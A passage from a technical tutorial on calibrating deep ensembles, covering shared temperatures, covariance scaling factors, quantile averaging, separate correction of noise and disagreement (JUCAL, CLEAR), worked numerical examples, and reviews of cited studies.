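The parameters α and β set the shape of the curve, and one can fit them by minimizing the NLL, as with a temperature. If both are 1, the average stays the same. If they are equal and larger than 1, the curve acts much like a temperature below 1. For example, α = β = 3 turns the 0.8 in the two-signal example into 0.942, while T = 1/2 turns it into 0.941. Equal values below 1 lower the confidence. Gneiting and Ranjan call the method "flexibly dispersive" because it can correct both under-confident and over-confident forecasts.

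Unequal parameters move the point where the curve switches from lowering probabilities to raising them. With α = 3 and β = 7, the rare-disease averages of 0.30, 0.175 and 0.05 become 0.54, 0.20 and 0.008. The true chances are 0.62, 0.17 and 0.024, so the fit is rough, but patients with two positive tests are now predicted to have the disease. This form of the method handles only two classes, and estimating two parameters takes more validation data than estimating a single temperature.

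## Gaussian predictions and a shared factor on the members' covariances

Temperatures and beta curves correct class probabilities, but many networks instead predict a number, such as the strength of a gust of wind, or several numbers, such as a position on a map. For these tasks, each member of a deep ensemble usually outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution. With several outputs, the variance becomes a covariance matrix, which can also describe how errors in different outputs are correlated.

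### The ensemble's covariance

Suppose member m predicts a Gaussian with mean $\mu_m$ and covariance $\Sigma_m$. The average of the M distributions is a mixture. To draw a value Y from it, one picks a member at random and draws from that member's Gaussian. The mean of Y is therefore $\bar\mu$, the average of the members' means. A draw from member m contributes $\Sigma_m + \mu_m\mu_m^\top$ to the average of $YY^\top$, so

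$$\mathbb{E}[YY^\top] = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl(\Sigma_m + \mu_m\mu_m^\top\bigr)$$

Subtracting $\bar\mu\bar\mu^\top$ gives the covariance of the mixture:

$$C = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\Sigma_m}_{\text{average member covariance}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(\mu_m-\bar\mu)(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^\top}_{\text{spread of the means}}$$

The spread is never negative in any direction, so the ensemble's predicted variance is never less than the average of its members' variances. Busk, Jørgensen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Calibrated Uncertainty for Molecular Property Prediction* that averaging should reduce the error, which calls for less uncertainty, but the predicted variance goes up.

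### An example with five members

Suppose an ensemble has M unbiased members that each predict a single output. Each member has a mean squared error of s² and predicts a variance of s², so each is calibrated. The correlation r between two members' errors is often high, because noise in the outcome affects every member's error equally. If noise makes up 80% of s² and the rest of each member's error is independent of the others', then r = 0.8.

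The error of the ensemble's mean is the average of the M errors. Its variance is

$$\frac{1}{M^2}\bigl[M s^2 + M(M-1)\,r s^2\bigr] = s^2(1-d), \qquad d = (1-r)\Bigl(1-\frac1M\Bigr)$$

For any outcome y, the members' squared errors also satisfy

$$\frac1M\sum_m(\mu_m-y)^2 = (\bar\mu-y)^2 + \frac1M\sum_m(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2$$

The left side averages s² and the squared error of the mean averages s²(1 − d), so the spread averages ds². The ensemble's predicted variance therefore averages s²(1 + d), which exceeds its mean squared error by 2ds², or twice the average spread, as in Krüger's general result.

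With five members and r = 0.8, d is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The ensemble states a variance of 1.16s², but its mean squared error is only 0.84s². If the errors are Gaussian, a nominal 95% interval of the average width covers about 98% of outcomes:

| Members | d | Stated variance | Mean squared error | Coverage of a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 95.0% |
| 2 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 97.0% |
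| 5 | 0.16 | 1.16 | 0.84 | 97.9% |
| 10 | 0.18 | 1.18 | 0.82 | 98.1% |
| Limit for very many | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 98.4% |

The variances are in units of s². A difference of three percentage points is large here, because the ensemble should miss 5% of outcomes and misses only about 2%.

### One factor for all members

The counterpart of a shared temperature is a factor c that multiplies every member's covariance and leaves the means alone. One chooses it on validation data so that the ensemble's NLL is as low as possible:

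$$\mathrm{NLL}(c) = -\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\Bigl[\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathcal N\bigl(y_i;\ \mu_m(x_i),\ c\,\Sigma_m(x_i)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

In the example, the factor changes the ensemble's variance from s²(1 + d) to s²(c + d). This equals the mean squared error s²(1 − d) if

$$c = 1-2d$$

For five members with r = 0.8, the shared factor is 0.68. Fitting a factor to each member separately would give 1, because the members are already calibrated. The shared factor makes the members over-confident, so each member's 95% interval covers only 89% of outcomes.

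The factor that minimizes the NLL can differ from the one that matches the variances. The two are equal if one replaces the mixture with a single Gaussian of the same mean and variance, as Lakshminarayanan and colleagues did, and if the members' variance and their spread are the same for every input. A mixture of several Gaussians has a different shape from a single Gaussian, so the factor that minimizes its NLL can be somewhat different.

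### When no factor is small enough

The factor shrinks the members' variances but not the spread of their means. If d is greater than 1/2, the spread alone exceeds the mean squared error, and c would have to be negative. This happens when the members' errors are largely independent, which with five members means r is below 0.375. With two members, it happens only if their errors are negatively correlated.

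Suppose the outcome contains little noise and five members' errors have a correlation of only 0.2. Then d = 0.64, so the spread contributes a variance of 0.64s², while the mean squared error is 0.36s². The search pushes c towards zero if it scores the ensemble as a single Gaussian. If it scores the full mixture, it stops at a positive value, because very narrow Gaussians would give most outcomes almost no probability, but the ensemble's variance is still too large.

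A factor on the total covariance C avoids this limit. In the example with r = 0.8, it has to be

$$\frac{1-d}{1+d} = \frac{0.84}{1.16} \approx 0.72$$

and with r = 0.2 it is 0.22. It is always positive unless the ensemble makes no errors at all. For a single Gaussian with K outputs, the factor with the lowest NLL even has a formula, where $e_i$ is the error of the ensemble's mean in case i:

$$k = \frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i^\top C_i^{-1} e_i$$

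To keep the mixture, one multiplies every member's covariance by $k$ and every mean's distance from $\bar\mu$ by $\sqrt{k}$, which moves the means towards $\bar\mu$.

The two factors give the same variance on average but not for each input. If the members' means lie twice as far apart as usual, their variance is 0.64s² instead of 0.16s². The shared factor then gives a total variance of 0.68s² + 0.64s² = 1.32s², while the factor on the total gives 0.72 × 1.64s² ≈ 1.19s². Where the members' means agree exactly, the two factors give 0.68s² and 0.72s². The shared factor therefore keeps more of the difference in variance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. That difference may still be the wrong size, and correcting it requires separate factors for noise and disagreement.

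### Several dimensions

In several dimensions, the members may disagree more in one direction than in another. Suppose five members predict a position, with independent errors of variance 1 in the east–west and north–south directions. The correlation between members' errors is 0.8 east–west but 0.55 north–south. The directions need factors of 0.68 and 0.28. If the ensemble is scored as a single Gaussian, the shared factor with the lowest NLL is about 0.53, which suits neither:

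| Direction | d | Factor needed | Stated variance with c = 0.53 | Mean squared error | Coverage of a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East–west | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 92% |
| North–south | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 98% |

The ensemble is now over-confident east–west, where the squared error divided by the stated variance averages 1.22, and under-confident north–south, where it averages 0.72. A check that combines the directions would hardly show this, because the mean of the two values is 0.97, close to the ideal value of 1.

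Separate factors for the two outputs would fix this example, but they would not help if the members predicted the wrong correlation between the outputs' errors. A shared scalar factor multiplies variances and covariances alike, so it leaves each member's correlations unchanged. If the members predict no correlation but the ensemble's errors lie mostly along a diagonal, its uncertainty regions will have the wrong shape at any size.

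### The spread-adjusted pool

Meteorologists used a shared factor before anyone applied it to deep ensembles. According to Gneiting and Ranjan, several groups had noticed from 2007 onwards that averages of nearly calibrated Gaussian weather forecasts were too wide, and had narrowed each Gaussian as an ad hoc remedy. Gneiting and Ranjan generalized the method and called it the spread-adjusted linear pool. It stretches or shrinks each forecast about its own median by a common factor, written γ here:

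$$G_\gamma(y) = \sum_i w_i\, F_i^0\!\left(\frac{y-\mu_i}{\gamma}\right)$$

$F_i^0$ is the cumulative distribution of forecast i, shifted so that its median is zero. For Gaussians, γ multiplies the standard deviation, so it multiplies the variance by c = γ². One of the early weather studies estimated values of γ between 0.65 and 1.03, which correspond to c between 0.42 and 1.06.

The weather forecasters needed such a correction because an average of distinct calibrated forecasts is always too wide, as Gneiting and Ranjan's dispersion theorem shows. Hora's 2004 proof had left open whether the average is too wide or too narrow. The theorem also shows that a linear pool is at least as dispersed as its least dispersed member, so changing the weights cannot remove the excess width. The theorem does not give the size of the excess, but the Gaussian calculation does.

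A simulation by Gneiting and Ranjan allows a check of that calculation. The outcome is

$$Y = X_0 + X_1 + X_2 + 1.1X_3 + \epsilon$$

where all five quantities on the right are independent and standard normal. Three forecasters all know $X_0$, and each also knows one of $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$. Each states the correct Gaussian given that knowledge. From 500 cases, Gneiting and Ranjan estimated a γ of 0.78, or a c of 0.61. Matching the variance, with the weights they estimated, would take a c of about 0.55. The difference is little more than one standard error.

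On 500 new cases, the individual forecasts had an NLL of 1.99 to 2.02, the plain linear pool 1.922 and the spread-adjusted pool 1.892. The beta-transformed pool, which for numerical forecasts applies its curve to the averaged cumulative probability, had a slightly lower NLL of 1.886. The stated standard deviation was 1.73 to 1.79 for the individual forecasts, 1.94 for the plain pool and 1.62 for the spread-adjusted pool.

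Gneiting and Ranjan also prove that the spread-adjusted pool cannot always reach the right dispersion. In their counterexample, all the forecasts are centred far to the same side of the actual outcomes, so narrowing or widening them does not help. They note that giving each forecast its own γ does not remove this limit and tends not to help in practice unless the forecasts differ drastically in dispersion.

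### Averaging quantiles instead of probabilities

Another way to avoid the extra width is to average the members' quantiles. A forecast's 90% quantile is the value that the outcome should stay below 90% of the time. The ensemble's 90% quantile is then the average of the members' 90% quantiles, and the same goes for every other percentage. For Gaussians, this means averaging the means and the standard deviations.

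*Aggregating Distribution Forecasts from Deep Ensembles* (Schulz, Köhler and Lerch, 2026) compares two ways of averaging a pair of Gaussians that have means of 7 and 10 and standard deviations of 1. Averaging probabilities gives a distribution with two peaks and a standard deviation of 1.8. Averaging quantiles gives a single Gaussian with a mean of 8.5 and a standard deviation of 1.

Quantile averaging removes only half of the excess variance when the members are calibrated. In the example with five members, it gives a variance of s², compared with 1.16s² for the linear pool and a mean squared error of 0.84s². A 95% interval therefore still covers almost 97% of outcomes. Multiplying the variance by 1 − d corrects the rest, and this factor is positive even if d exceeds 1/2. The drawback is that the predicted variance no longer reflects how far apart the means are. If the members make very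 different predictions for an unfamiliar input, quantile averaging adds nothing to their individual uncertainties.

Schulz and colleagues compared the two methods on twelve data sets with 308 to 378,833 examples each. They built ensembles of 2 to 20 members in seven ways, including random initial weights, random resamples of the data and several forms of dropout. The networks output a Gaussian, a flexible quantile function or a histogram. The main score was the continuous ranked probability score, a proper score that adds up the squared errors of the forecast probabilities over all thresholds.

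The linear pool and plain quantile averaging both improved on the average member. For networks with Gaussian outputs, each did better than the other about equally often, but for histograms, quantile averaging did better in about three quarters of the comparisons. Quantile averaging did better when the members were calibrated or under-confident, and the linear pool did better when they were over-confident.

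Two of their cases show that the better way to combine members depends on how over-confident the members are. On Kin8nm, a benchmark with 8,192 examples, Gaussian members drawn from a Bayesian neural network were over-confident. The linear pool added too much width and became under-confident, while quantile averaging was calibrated. On the Boston housing data, with only 506 examples, networks trained on random resamples were strongly over-confident. There the linear pool added about the right amount of width, while quantile averaging corrected only a little of the over-confidence.

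These experiments also show that averaging makes an ensemble under-confident in two ways. The linear pool lengthened the 90% intervals in almost every case. Plain quantile averaging leaves the intervals' average length unchanged, but the averaged forecast was more accurate, so in most cases its intervals also covered more outcomes than the members' intervals did.

Schulz and colleagues also tried correcting the quantile average with one or two fitted parameters. For Gaussians, the corrected forecast has

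$$\mu = a + w\sum_m \mu_m, \qquad \sigma = w\sum_m \sigma_m$$

With a = 0 and w = 1/M, this is plain quantile averaging. A smaller w narrows the forecast but also pulls its mean towards zero, and the constant a can only offset that shift on average. A shared factor on the covariances does not shift the mean this way. Fitting both a and w most often gave the best score, especially on larger data sets, but it was the worst of the quantile methods on the Boston data, where only about 91 examples were available for fitting.

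They did not correct the linear pool, and they left a comparison with a corrected pool to future work. Their results favor quantile averaging over an uncorrected pool of calibrated members, but do not show that it beats a pool with a shared factor. They also considered only one output at a time. Quantiles depend on ordering the outcomes from low to high, and there is no agreed equivalent for several outputs, whereas a factor on covariance matrices works in any number of dimensions.

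### A study of missile aerodynamics

Yang and Yee (2023), in *Towards Reliable Uncertainty Quantification via Deep Ensemble in Multi-output Regression Task*, measured how an ensemble's calibration changes with its size, using ensembles of 2, 4, 8 and 16 networks. The networks predicted six aerodynamic coefficients of a missile, such as the normal force and the pitching moment, from its speed and four angles. The data were 9,800 results from an engineering program, split into 80% for training, 10% for fitting corrections and 10% for testing.

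As the number of networks grew, the ensemble's intervals exceeded their nominal coverage by more. The paper's main text correctly calls this under-confidence, but the abstract calls it "underestimation of uncertainty", which is the opposite. Yang and Yee explain the trend with an identity like Rahaman and Thiery's. They show that, for each case, the squared error minus the stated variance is lower for the ensemble than for the average member by twice the spread of the members' means.

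As a correction, they multiplied the ensemble's total standard deviation by a factor with the lowest NLL, fitted separately for each of the six coefficients. The table compares the fitted factors with the lowest factor that disagreement alone could require:

| Networks | Mean fitted factor | Range over the six coefficients | Lowest factor if members are calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.771 | 0.549 to 1.061 | 0.577 |
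| 4 | 0.345 | 0.257 to 0.472 | 0.378 |
| 8 | 0.186 | 0.133 to 0.270 | 0.258 |
| 16 | 0.135 | 0.088 to 0.199 | 0.180 |

With 16 networks, the stated standard deviations were thus about seven times too large. The last column follows from the formula for d. Disagreement has its greatest effect when the members' errors are uncorrelated, unless they are negatively correlated. Then d = 1 − 1/M, and the factor on the standard deviation is

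$$\sqrt{\frac{1-d}{1+d}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2M-1}}$$

With four or more networks, the mean fitted factor is below this limit, so disagreement among calibrated networks cannot explain all of the under-confidence. At least some of the networks were probably under-confident on their own, though Yang and Yee do not report each network's calibration.

The ensembles' accuracy also suggests that d was small. If the networks' errors had been uncorrelated, going from 2 to 16 networks would have cut the root mean squared error (RMSE) by a factor of 2.8. Yang and Yee found no significant difference, which suggests that the networks shared most of their errors. This evidence is weaker, since the RMSE depends mainly on the largest errors. Still, the study is better evidence that large ensembles can need a correction than that averaging alone made the correction necessary.

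One scalar may not be enough to calibrate several outputs. The factors for two networks ranged from a 45% reduction in the standard deviation for the normal force to a 6% increase for the axial force, so a common factor would have left at least one of these outputs badly calibrated.

Yang and Yee give exact results before and after the correction only for the ensemble of two, which needed it least. They compare it with Gaussian process regression, an older method that engineers often use when they need predictions with uncertainties:

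| | Gaussian process | Two networks, uncorrected | Two networks, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 0.029 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Coverage error | 0.150 | 0.076 | 0.034 |
| Variance error | 0.256 | 0.206 | 0.159 |

The coverage error is the average gap between nominal and actual coverage for intervals from 10% to 90%. The variance error is the relative gap between the stated standard deviation and the RMSE, averaged over 20 bins of test cases. The correction more than halved the coverage error but reduced the variance error by less than a quarter. Yang and Yee list the same NLL, −4.145, before and after the correction. That is probably a mistake, since the correction changed the standard deviations and was chosen to lower the NLL.

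The improvement was greater for larger ensembles, and after correction all four sizes were about equally well calibrated. Since they were also about equally accurate, Yang and Yee preferred two networks, which took an eighth as long to train as sixteen.

Engineers use such uncertainties to choose which design to simulate next, favoring designs that may be better than the best so far. Yang and Yee calculated one round of these choices and found that the correction changed them considerably, mainly in one of the fin angles. They did not finish the search, so the study does not show that the corrected ensemble finds better designs.

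### Ensembles without stated variances

In many ensembles, each member predicts only a value, and the spread of these values is the ensemble's only measure of uncertainty. These ensembles are often over-confident because the spread does not include errors that all the members share.

In the example with five members and r = 0.8, the usual estimate of the spread, which divides by M − 1, averages s²(1 − r) = 0.2s². The mean squared error is 0.84s², so the variance is too small by a factor of 4.2. A nominal 95% interval based on this average variance covers only 66% of outcomes. The same five means produced under-confidence earlier, when each member also predicted a variance. If the correlation between the five members' errors is below 4/9, the spread alone is too large.

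These ensembles are common in atomistic modelling, where networks predict the energies of molecules and materials in place of slow quantum-mechanical calculations. Grasselli, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling*, cite a study that found over-confident ensembles and concluded that each chemical system and network design needs its own calibration. The usual correction multiplies the spread $\sigma^2(x_i)$ by a factor that minimizes the Gaussian NLL on n validation cases:

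$$\alpha^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\bigl(y_i-\bar y(x_i)\bigr)^2}{\sigma^2(x_i)}$$

With few members, this formula gives too large a value. The predictions of a small ensemble sometimes lie close together by chance, and dividing by a tiny spread produces a huge term. Grasselli and colleagues therefore give a corrected version for small M:

$$\alpha^2 = -\frac1M + \frac{M-3}{M-1}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\bigl(y_i-\bar y(x_i)\bigr)^2}{\sigma^2(x_i)}$$

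The fraction (M − 3)/(M − 1) offsets the effect of chance agreement if the members' predictions vary like draws from a Gaussian. The term −1/M removes the part of the error that comes from having only M members. The formula requires at least four members because the fraction is zero with three.

For the five members in the example, the uncorrected formula gives 8.4 on average, twice the factor of 4.2 that matches the mean squared error. The corrected formula gives −0.2 + 0.5 × 8.4 = 4.0, which is the factor for a very large ensemble and close to the 4.2 needed here.

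Kellner and Ceriotti (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification by direct propagation of shallow ensembles*, describe how to apply such a factor to the members themselves. Each prediction moves away from the ensemble's mean, or towards it, by the factor α:

$$y^{(m)} \leftarrow \bar y + \alpha\,\bigl(y^{(m)}-\bar y\bigr)$$

Anything computed from the adjusted members, such as the forces on the atoms, then reflects the correction too.

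They also tested how much scaling helps, using ten standard regression data sets. Their score is 100% if the stated uncertainty equals the size of every error, and 0% if it always equals the RMSE. Without scaling, ensembles of five networks trained only to predict values scored between −283% and −4,120% on nine data sets and 12% on the tenth. Scaling raised the scores greatly, but most stayed negative, typically between −14% and −52%, so the scaled spread was usually a worse guide to the error than a single constant. One likely reason is that five predictions give a very noisy estimate of the spread, and a constant factor cannot correct that noise. Ensembles whose members also predicted variances had positive average scores after scaling, between about 2% and 48%.

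## What a single factor cannot correct

A single temperature, or a single factor on the covariances, changes confidence in the same direction for every input. But an ensemble may need more confidence on inputs that resemble its training data and less on inputs that do not.

Rahaman and Thiery saw signs of this in their ensembles trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They measured how far each test image was from the nearest training image, using a separate network that places similar images close together. Confidence fell as the distance grew, but accuracy fell faster, so over-confidence increased with distance for every amount of mixup they used in training.

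### Two kinds of input with the same average

Suppose 80% of the validation inputs are familiar and 20% are unfamiliar. On the familiar inputs, two members each give an event a probability of 0.80, and the event happens in 90% of cases. On the unfamiliar inputs, one member gives 0.98 and the other 0.62, and the event happens in 60% of cases.

The average is 0.80 on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Over all inputs the event happens 84% of the time, so pool-then-calibrate raises every 0.80 to 0.84. The ensemble is now calibrated by the exact definition, but its probability is 6 points too low on the familiar inputs and 24 points too high on the unfamiliar ones.

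Wu and Gales made an early attempt to go beyond a single temperature. They sorted predictions into regions by the ensemble's confidence, for example below 0.3, from 0.3 to 0.6, and above 0.6, and fitted a temperature for each region. With six regions, the results for their CIFAR-100 ensembles were:

| Design | ECE, one temperature | ECE, six temperatures | NLL, one | NLL, six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
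| LeNet | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.929 | 1.928 |
| DenseNet-100 | 1.8% | 1.3% | 0.685 | 0.678 |
| DenseNet-121 | 1.6% | 1.7% | 0.632 | 0.632 |
| Wide ResNet | 1.8% | 1.2% | 0.612 | 0.610 |

Wu and Gales describe the six temperatures as the best method, but they lowered ECE for only two of the four designs. The margins of error were between 0.2 and 1 percentage points, so even those gains are uncertain. Using six temperatures instead of one also means estimating five more parameters from the same 5,000 validation images. The temperature jumps at the border between two regions, which can reverse the order of two predictions' confidence. With two classes and a border at 0.6, a temperature of 0.5 below the border and 1 above it would raise 0.59 to 0.67 and leave 0.61 unchanged.

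Region-specific temperatures cannot help in the example above, because both kinds of input have an average of 0.80 and fall into the same region. The only visible difference between them is whether the members agree.

### Noise and ignorance

Researchers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the outcome and would remain even if we knew the exact probability of every outcome given the input. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing those probabilities, usually because there were too few relevant training examples.

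More training examples reduce epistemic uncertainty but not the noise. Measuring more about each case can reduce the noise. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of using a house's price and floor area to predict whether it will sell within a month. Many houses with the same price and area have different outcomes. More examples would not change that, but adding the location would explain part of the difference.

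In an ensemble, the members' own probabilities serve as an estimate of the noise, and their disagreement as an estimate of the ignorance. Heiss and colleagues compare this to consulting several doctors. If every doctor is unsure of the diagnosis, that resembles noise. If each is sure of a different diagnosis, that resembles ignorance. A common way to put numbers on the two parts uses the entropy H introduced earlier:

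$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m H\bigl(p^{(m)}\bigr)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{H(\bar p) - \frac1M\sum_m H\bigl(p^{(m)}\bigr)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

In the example, total uncertainty is 0.50 for both kinds of input. It is all aleatoric for the familiar kind, but 0.38 aleatoric and 0.12 epistemic for the unfamiliar kind.

Both parts are estimates, and either can be wrong. If all the members are too simple for the task, such as straight-line models of a curved relationship, they may agree closely on a wrong answer, and the formula counts their shared error as noise. Disagreement also depends on training choices made for other reasons. Training each member on its own random resample of the data increases disagreement, and the batch size, learning rate and initial weights also affect it.

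The estimate of noise can also include uncertainty that combining the members' information would remove. In the earlier example with two independent signals, the members' average entropy is 0.50, but someone who used both signals would have an entropy of only 0.37. *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026) adds that popular methods produce strongly correlated aleatoric and epistemic estimates, which it describes as unrealistic.

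### Two constants for a classifier

JUCAL, the method of Heiss and colleagues, corrects the two parts separately. It starts from the logits of the trained members and proceeds in four steps:

1. Divide every member's logits by a constant $c_1$, as with a shared temperature.
2. Take the mean of these logits over the members, and multiply each member's distance from that mean by a second constant, $c_2$. Values above 1 move the members apart, and values below 1 move them together.
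3. Apply the softmax to each member and average the resulting probabilities.
4. Compute the NLL of this average on validation data, and repeat with other values of $c_1$ and $c_2$ until it is as low as possible.

Writing $\bar z$ for the mean of the members' original logits, the prediction is

$$\bar p(c_1,c_2) = \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\bar z + c_2\,\bigl(z^{(m)}-\bar z\bigr)}{c_1}\right)$$

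With $c_2 = 1$, JUCAL is the same as using a shared temperature. With $c_2 = 0$, every member's logits move to the ensemble mean, so JUCAL averages the logits and applies temperature $c_1$. Because JUCAL includes both methods, its NLL on the validation data cannot be higher than theirs if the search is thorough.

In the example, the best values are $c_1 = 0.63$ and $c_2 = 1.8$:

| | Familiar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs |
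|---|---|---|
| Members | 0.80 and 0.80 | 0.98 and 0.62 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Average after step 1 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Members after step 2 | 0.90 and 0.90 | 1.00 and 0.20 |
| Final average | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| True chance | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The first constant raises confidence everywhere. The second has no effect where the members agree, but where they disagree it moves one of them to the other side of 0.5, which lowers the average. The NLL falls from 0.445 without correction to 0.395. Pool-then-calibrate lowers it only to 0.440, and the best shared temperature lowers it only to 0.427.

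Stretching the disagreement between members matters most for inputs far from the training data. Heiss and colleagues explain that many networks extrapolate their logits almost linearly. Suppose that at a distance d from the data, one member's log odds are d and the other's are 3d. As d grows, both probabilities approach 1 at any temperature. Tripling each member's deviation from the mean log odds ($c_2 = 3$) while leaving the mean unchanged ($c_1 = 1$) gives log odds of −d and 5d, so the average probability approaches 0.5.

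The constants do not separate the two kinds of uncertainty cleanly. When Heiss and colleagues varied them for five image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a large $c_2$ could also lower the estimate of noise, and a large $c_1$ could lower the estimate of ignorance.

### Results on text

Heiss and colleagues tested JUCAL on stored predictions from fine-tuned language models with 17 million to 770 million parameters, including versions of GPT-2, BERT and T5. The models classified texts in six tasks, such as sorting news articles by topic or judging whether a film review is positive. For each task, one group of models was trained on all the training data and another on a tenth of it.

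From each group, they built an ensemble of 5 models and one of 50 by repeatedly adding the model that most lowered the average's NLL on the validation data. The larger ensemble could contain the same model several times. They then compared no correction, pool-then-calibrate and JUCAL. With all the training data, the NLL on test texts was:

| Task | 5 models: none | Pool-then-calibrate | JUCAL | 50 models: none | Pool-then-calibrate | JUCAL |
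|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.029 | 0.035 | 0.033 | 0.029 |
| News | 0.168 | 0.162 | 0.148 | 0.154 | 0.151 | 0.142 |
| SST-2 | 0.136 | 0.121 | 0.114 | 0.114 | 0.113 | 0.109 |
| SetFit | 0.547 | 0.543 | 0.497 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.497 |
| Tweet | 0.510 | 0.501 | 0.477 | 0.476 | 0.476 | 0.468 |
| IMDB | 0.117 | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.105 | 0.104 | 0.098 |

Compared with pool-then-calibrate, JUCAL lowered the NLL by 1% to 17% for ensembles of 5 models and by 2% to 13% for ensembles of 50. A single temperature barely improved most of the larger ensembles, probably because the selection had already favored combinations whose uncorrected average scored well. These ensembles' overall confidence was about right, but JUCAL still cut the NLL by 6% on SetFit.

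JUCAL's gains over pool-then-calibrate were smaller for models trained on a tenth of the data. With 50 such models, the two methods had the same NLL on Tweet (0.498), JUCAL was slightly worse on IMDB (0.1257 against 0.1255), and its gain on SST-2 was under 1%.

Heiss and colleagues also argue that JUCAL can save computation, because 5 models with JUCAL can outperform 50 models with a single temperature. Measured by NLL, this was true on four of the six tasks with all the training data, but on only one with a tenth of the data.

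JUCAL's advantage may not come entirely from the second constant. Scaling the members before averaging, without $c_2$, gave the second-best results overall, although it was among the worst methods by ECE. Scaling before averaging can change how inputs rank by the ensemble's certainty, while a single temperature applied afterwards hardly changes that ranking. This difference affects how many classes must be listed per input to include the correct one 99% of the time. On SetFit, which has three classes, the average for the 5 models was 2.66 classes with pool-then-calibrate and 2.24 with JUCAL.

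There is some evidence that the second constant acts on something like a lack of knowledge. In the corrected ensembles of 50 models, the epistemic part was smaller in all six tasks when the models had more training data, while the aleatoric part showed no consistent change. For the ensembles of 5, the same was true in five of the six tasks.

All the validation sets contained at least 5,000 texts. Fitting two constants to only 50 or 100 examples may be risky, because even one temperature sometimes went badly wrong when Fredsgaard and Schmidt fitted it to that many images.

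### Two factors for numerical predictions

For Gaussian members, the same idea means replacing the shared covariance factor with two factors, a for the members' covariances and b for the spread of their means:

$$C = \frac{a}{M}\sum_{m}\Sigma_m + \frac{b}{M}\sum_{m}(\mu_m-\bar\mu)(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^\top$$

In the earlier example with five members of variance s², the shared factor (a = 0.68 and b = 1) matches the mean squared error on average, and so do a = 0.84 and b = 0. The two choices give different variances only where the spread differs from its average. If the spread is four times its average, the shared factor gives a variance of 1.32s², while the other choice still gives 0.84s². Choosing between them requires validation data that includes inputs on which the members disagree by different amounts.

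Azizi, Bodik and colleagues (2025), in *CLEAR*, developed a two-factor method for prediction intervals, which do not require a Gaussian. Its interval around a prediction $\hat f(x)$ is

$$\hat f(x) \pm \bigl(\gamma_1\, A(x) + \gamma_2\, E(x)\bigr)$$

where A is an estimate of the noise and E an estimate of the ignorance, each of which may differ above and below the prediction. In the main version, Azizi and colleagues select the best of several kinds of model and train it on 100 random resamples of the data. The median of the 100 predictions is $\hat f$, and their spread gives E. To get A, they train further models to predict how large the errors of $\hat f$ typically are for a given input.

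The method then fits the two factors on held-out data. For each of more than 4,000 values of the ratio $\lambda = \gamma_2/\gamma_1$, it finds the smallest $\gamma_1$ at which the intervals cover the desired share of outcomes, here 95%. It keeps the ratio with the lowest quantile loss, a proper score that penalizes both wide intervals and outcomes that fall outside them.

Azizi and colleagues compared this with intervals based on only one of the two parts, each with a fitted correction of its own. They used 17 datasets, on topics such as house prices and the noise of aircraft wings, and split each in ten random ways. The figures show how much worse the alternatives were than CLEAR on average, with all intervals adjusted to the same coverage before measuring width:

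| Intervals based on | Extra width | Extra quantile loss |
|---|---|---|
| The ensemble's spread alone | 17.5% | 15.8% |
| Noise, estimated directly from the outcomes | 28.3% | 34.4% |
| Noise, estimated from the ensemble's errors | 3.0% | 9.4% |

CLEAR did best on 15 of the 17 datasets, but most of its advantage over the direct estimate of noise came from modelling the ensemble's errors instead of the outcomes. Once the noise model was also fitted to those errors, adding disagreement narrowed the intervals by only about 3%.

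The method also works with deep ensembles. When Azizi and colleagues took E from a deep ensemble and A from a neural network that predicts quantiles, the combined intervals were 29% and 13% narrower than those from either part alone. An earlier method, UACQR, adjusts only the ignorance part and leaves the noise estimate unchanged. It did clearly worse than CLEAR on 14 datasets, but on an insurance dataset CLEAR's intervals were 16% and 19% wider than those from UACQR's two versions.

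In data on house prices in Ames, Iowa, the balance between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty changed with the number of features and the amount of training data. With only 2 of the 80 features, the epistemic part of the intervals was 0.03 times as large as the aleatoric part. With all 80 it was 7.7 times as large, and with all 80 but only a fifth of the training data, it was 250 times as large. The exact value of that last ratio means little, because λ was 100, the highest value in the range used for the main experiments.

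Adding the two widths is a simplification. If noise and ignorance were independent and Gaussian, their variances would add, so widths of 3 and 4 would combine to 5, not 7. The fitted factors can correct for this on average but not for every input. Azizi and colleagues also warn that the two factors could overfit on small calibration sets, though theirs all had at least 150 examples.

### When the inputs change

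A correction fitted on familiar data reflects the mix of inputs in that data. In the example with two members, suppose the share of unfamiliar inputs rises from 20% to 80%. The event then happens in 66% of cases, so the uncorrected average of 0.80 is 14 points too high and the corrected 0.84 is 18 points too high. JUCAL's predictions of 0.90 and 0.60 remain correct as long as the members' behavior on each kind of input does not change.

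An early result seemed more encouraging for a single temperature. Rahaman and Thiery applied their CIFAR-10 ensemble, trained on 1,000 images with mixup, to test images with added random noise:

| | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 59.4% | 6.6% | 1.237 |
| Ensemble, uncorrected | 64.6% | 15.1% | 1.145 |
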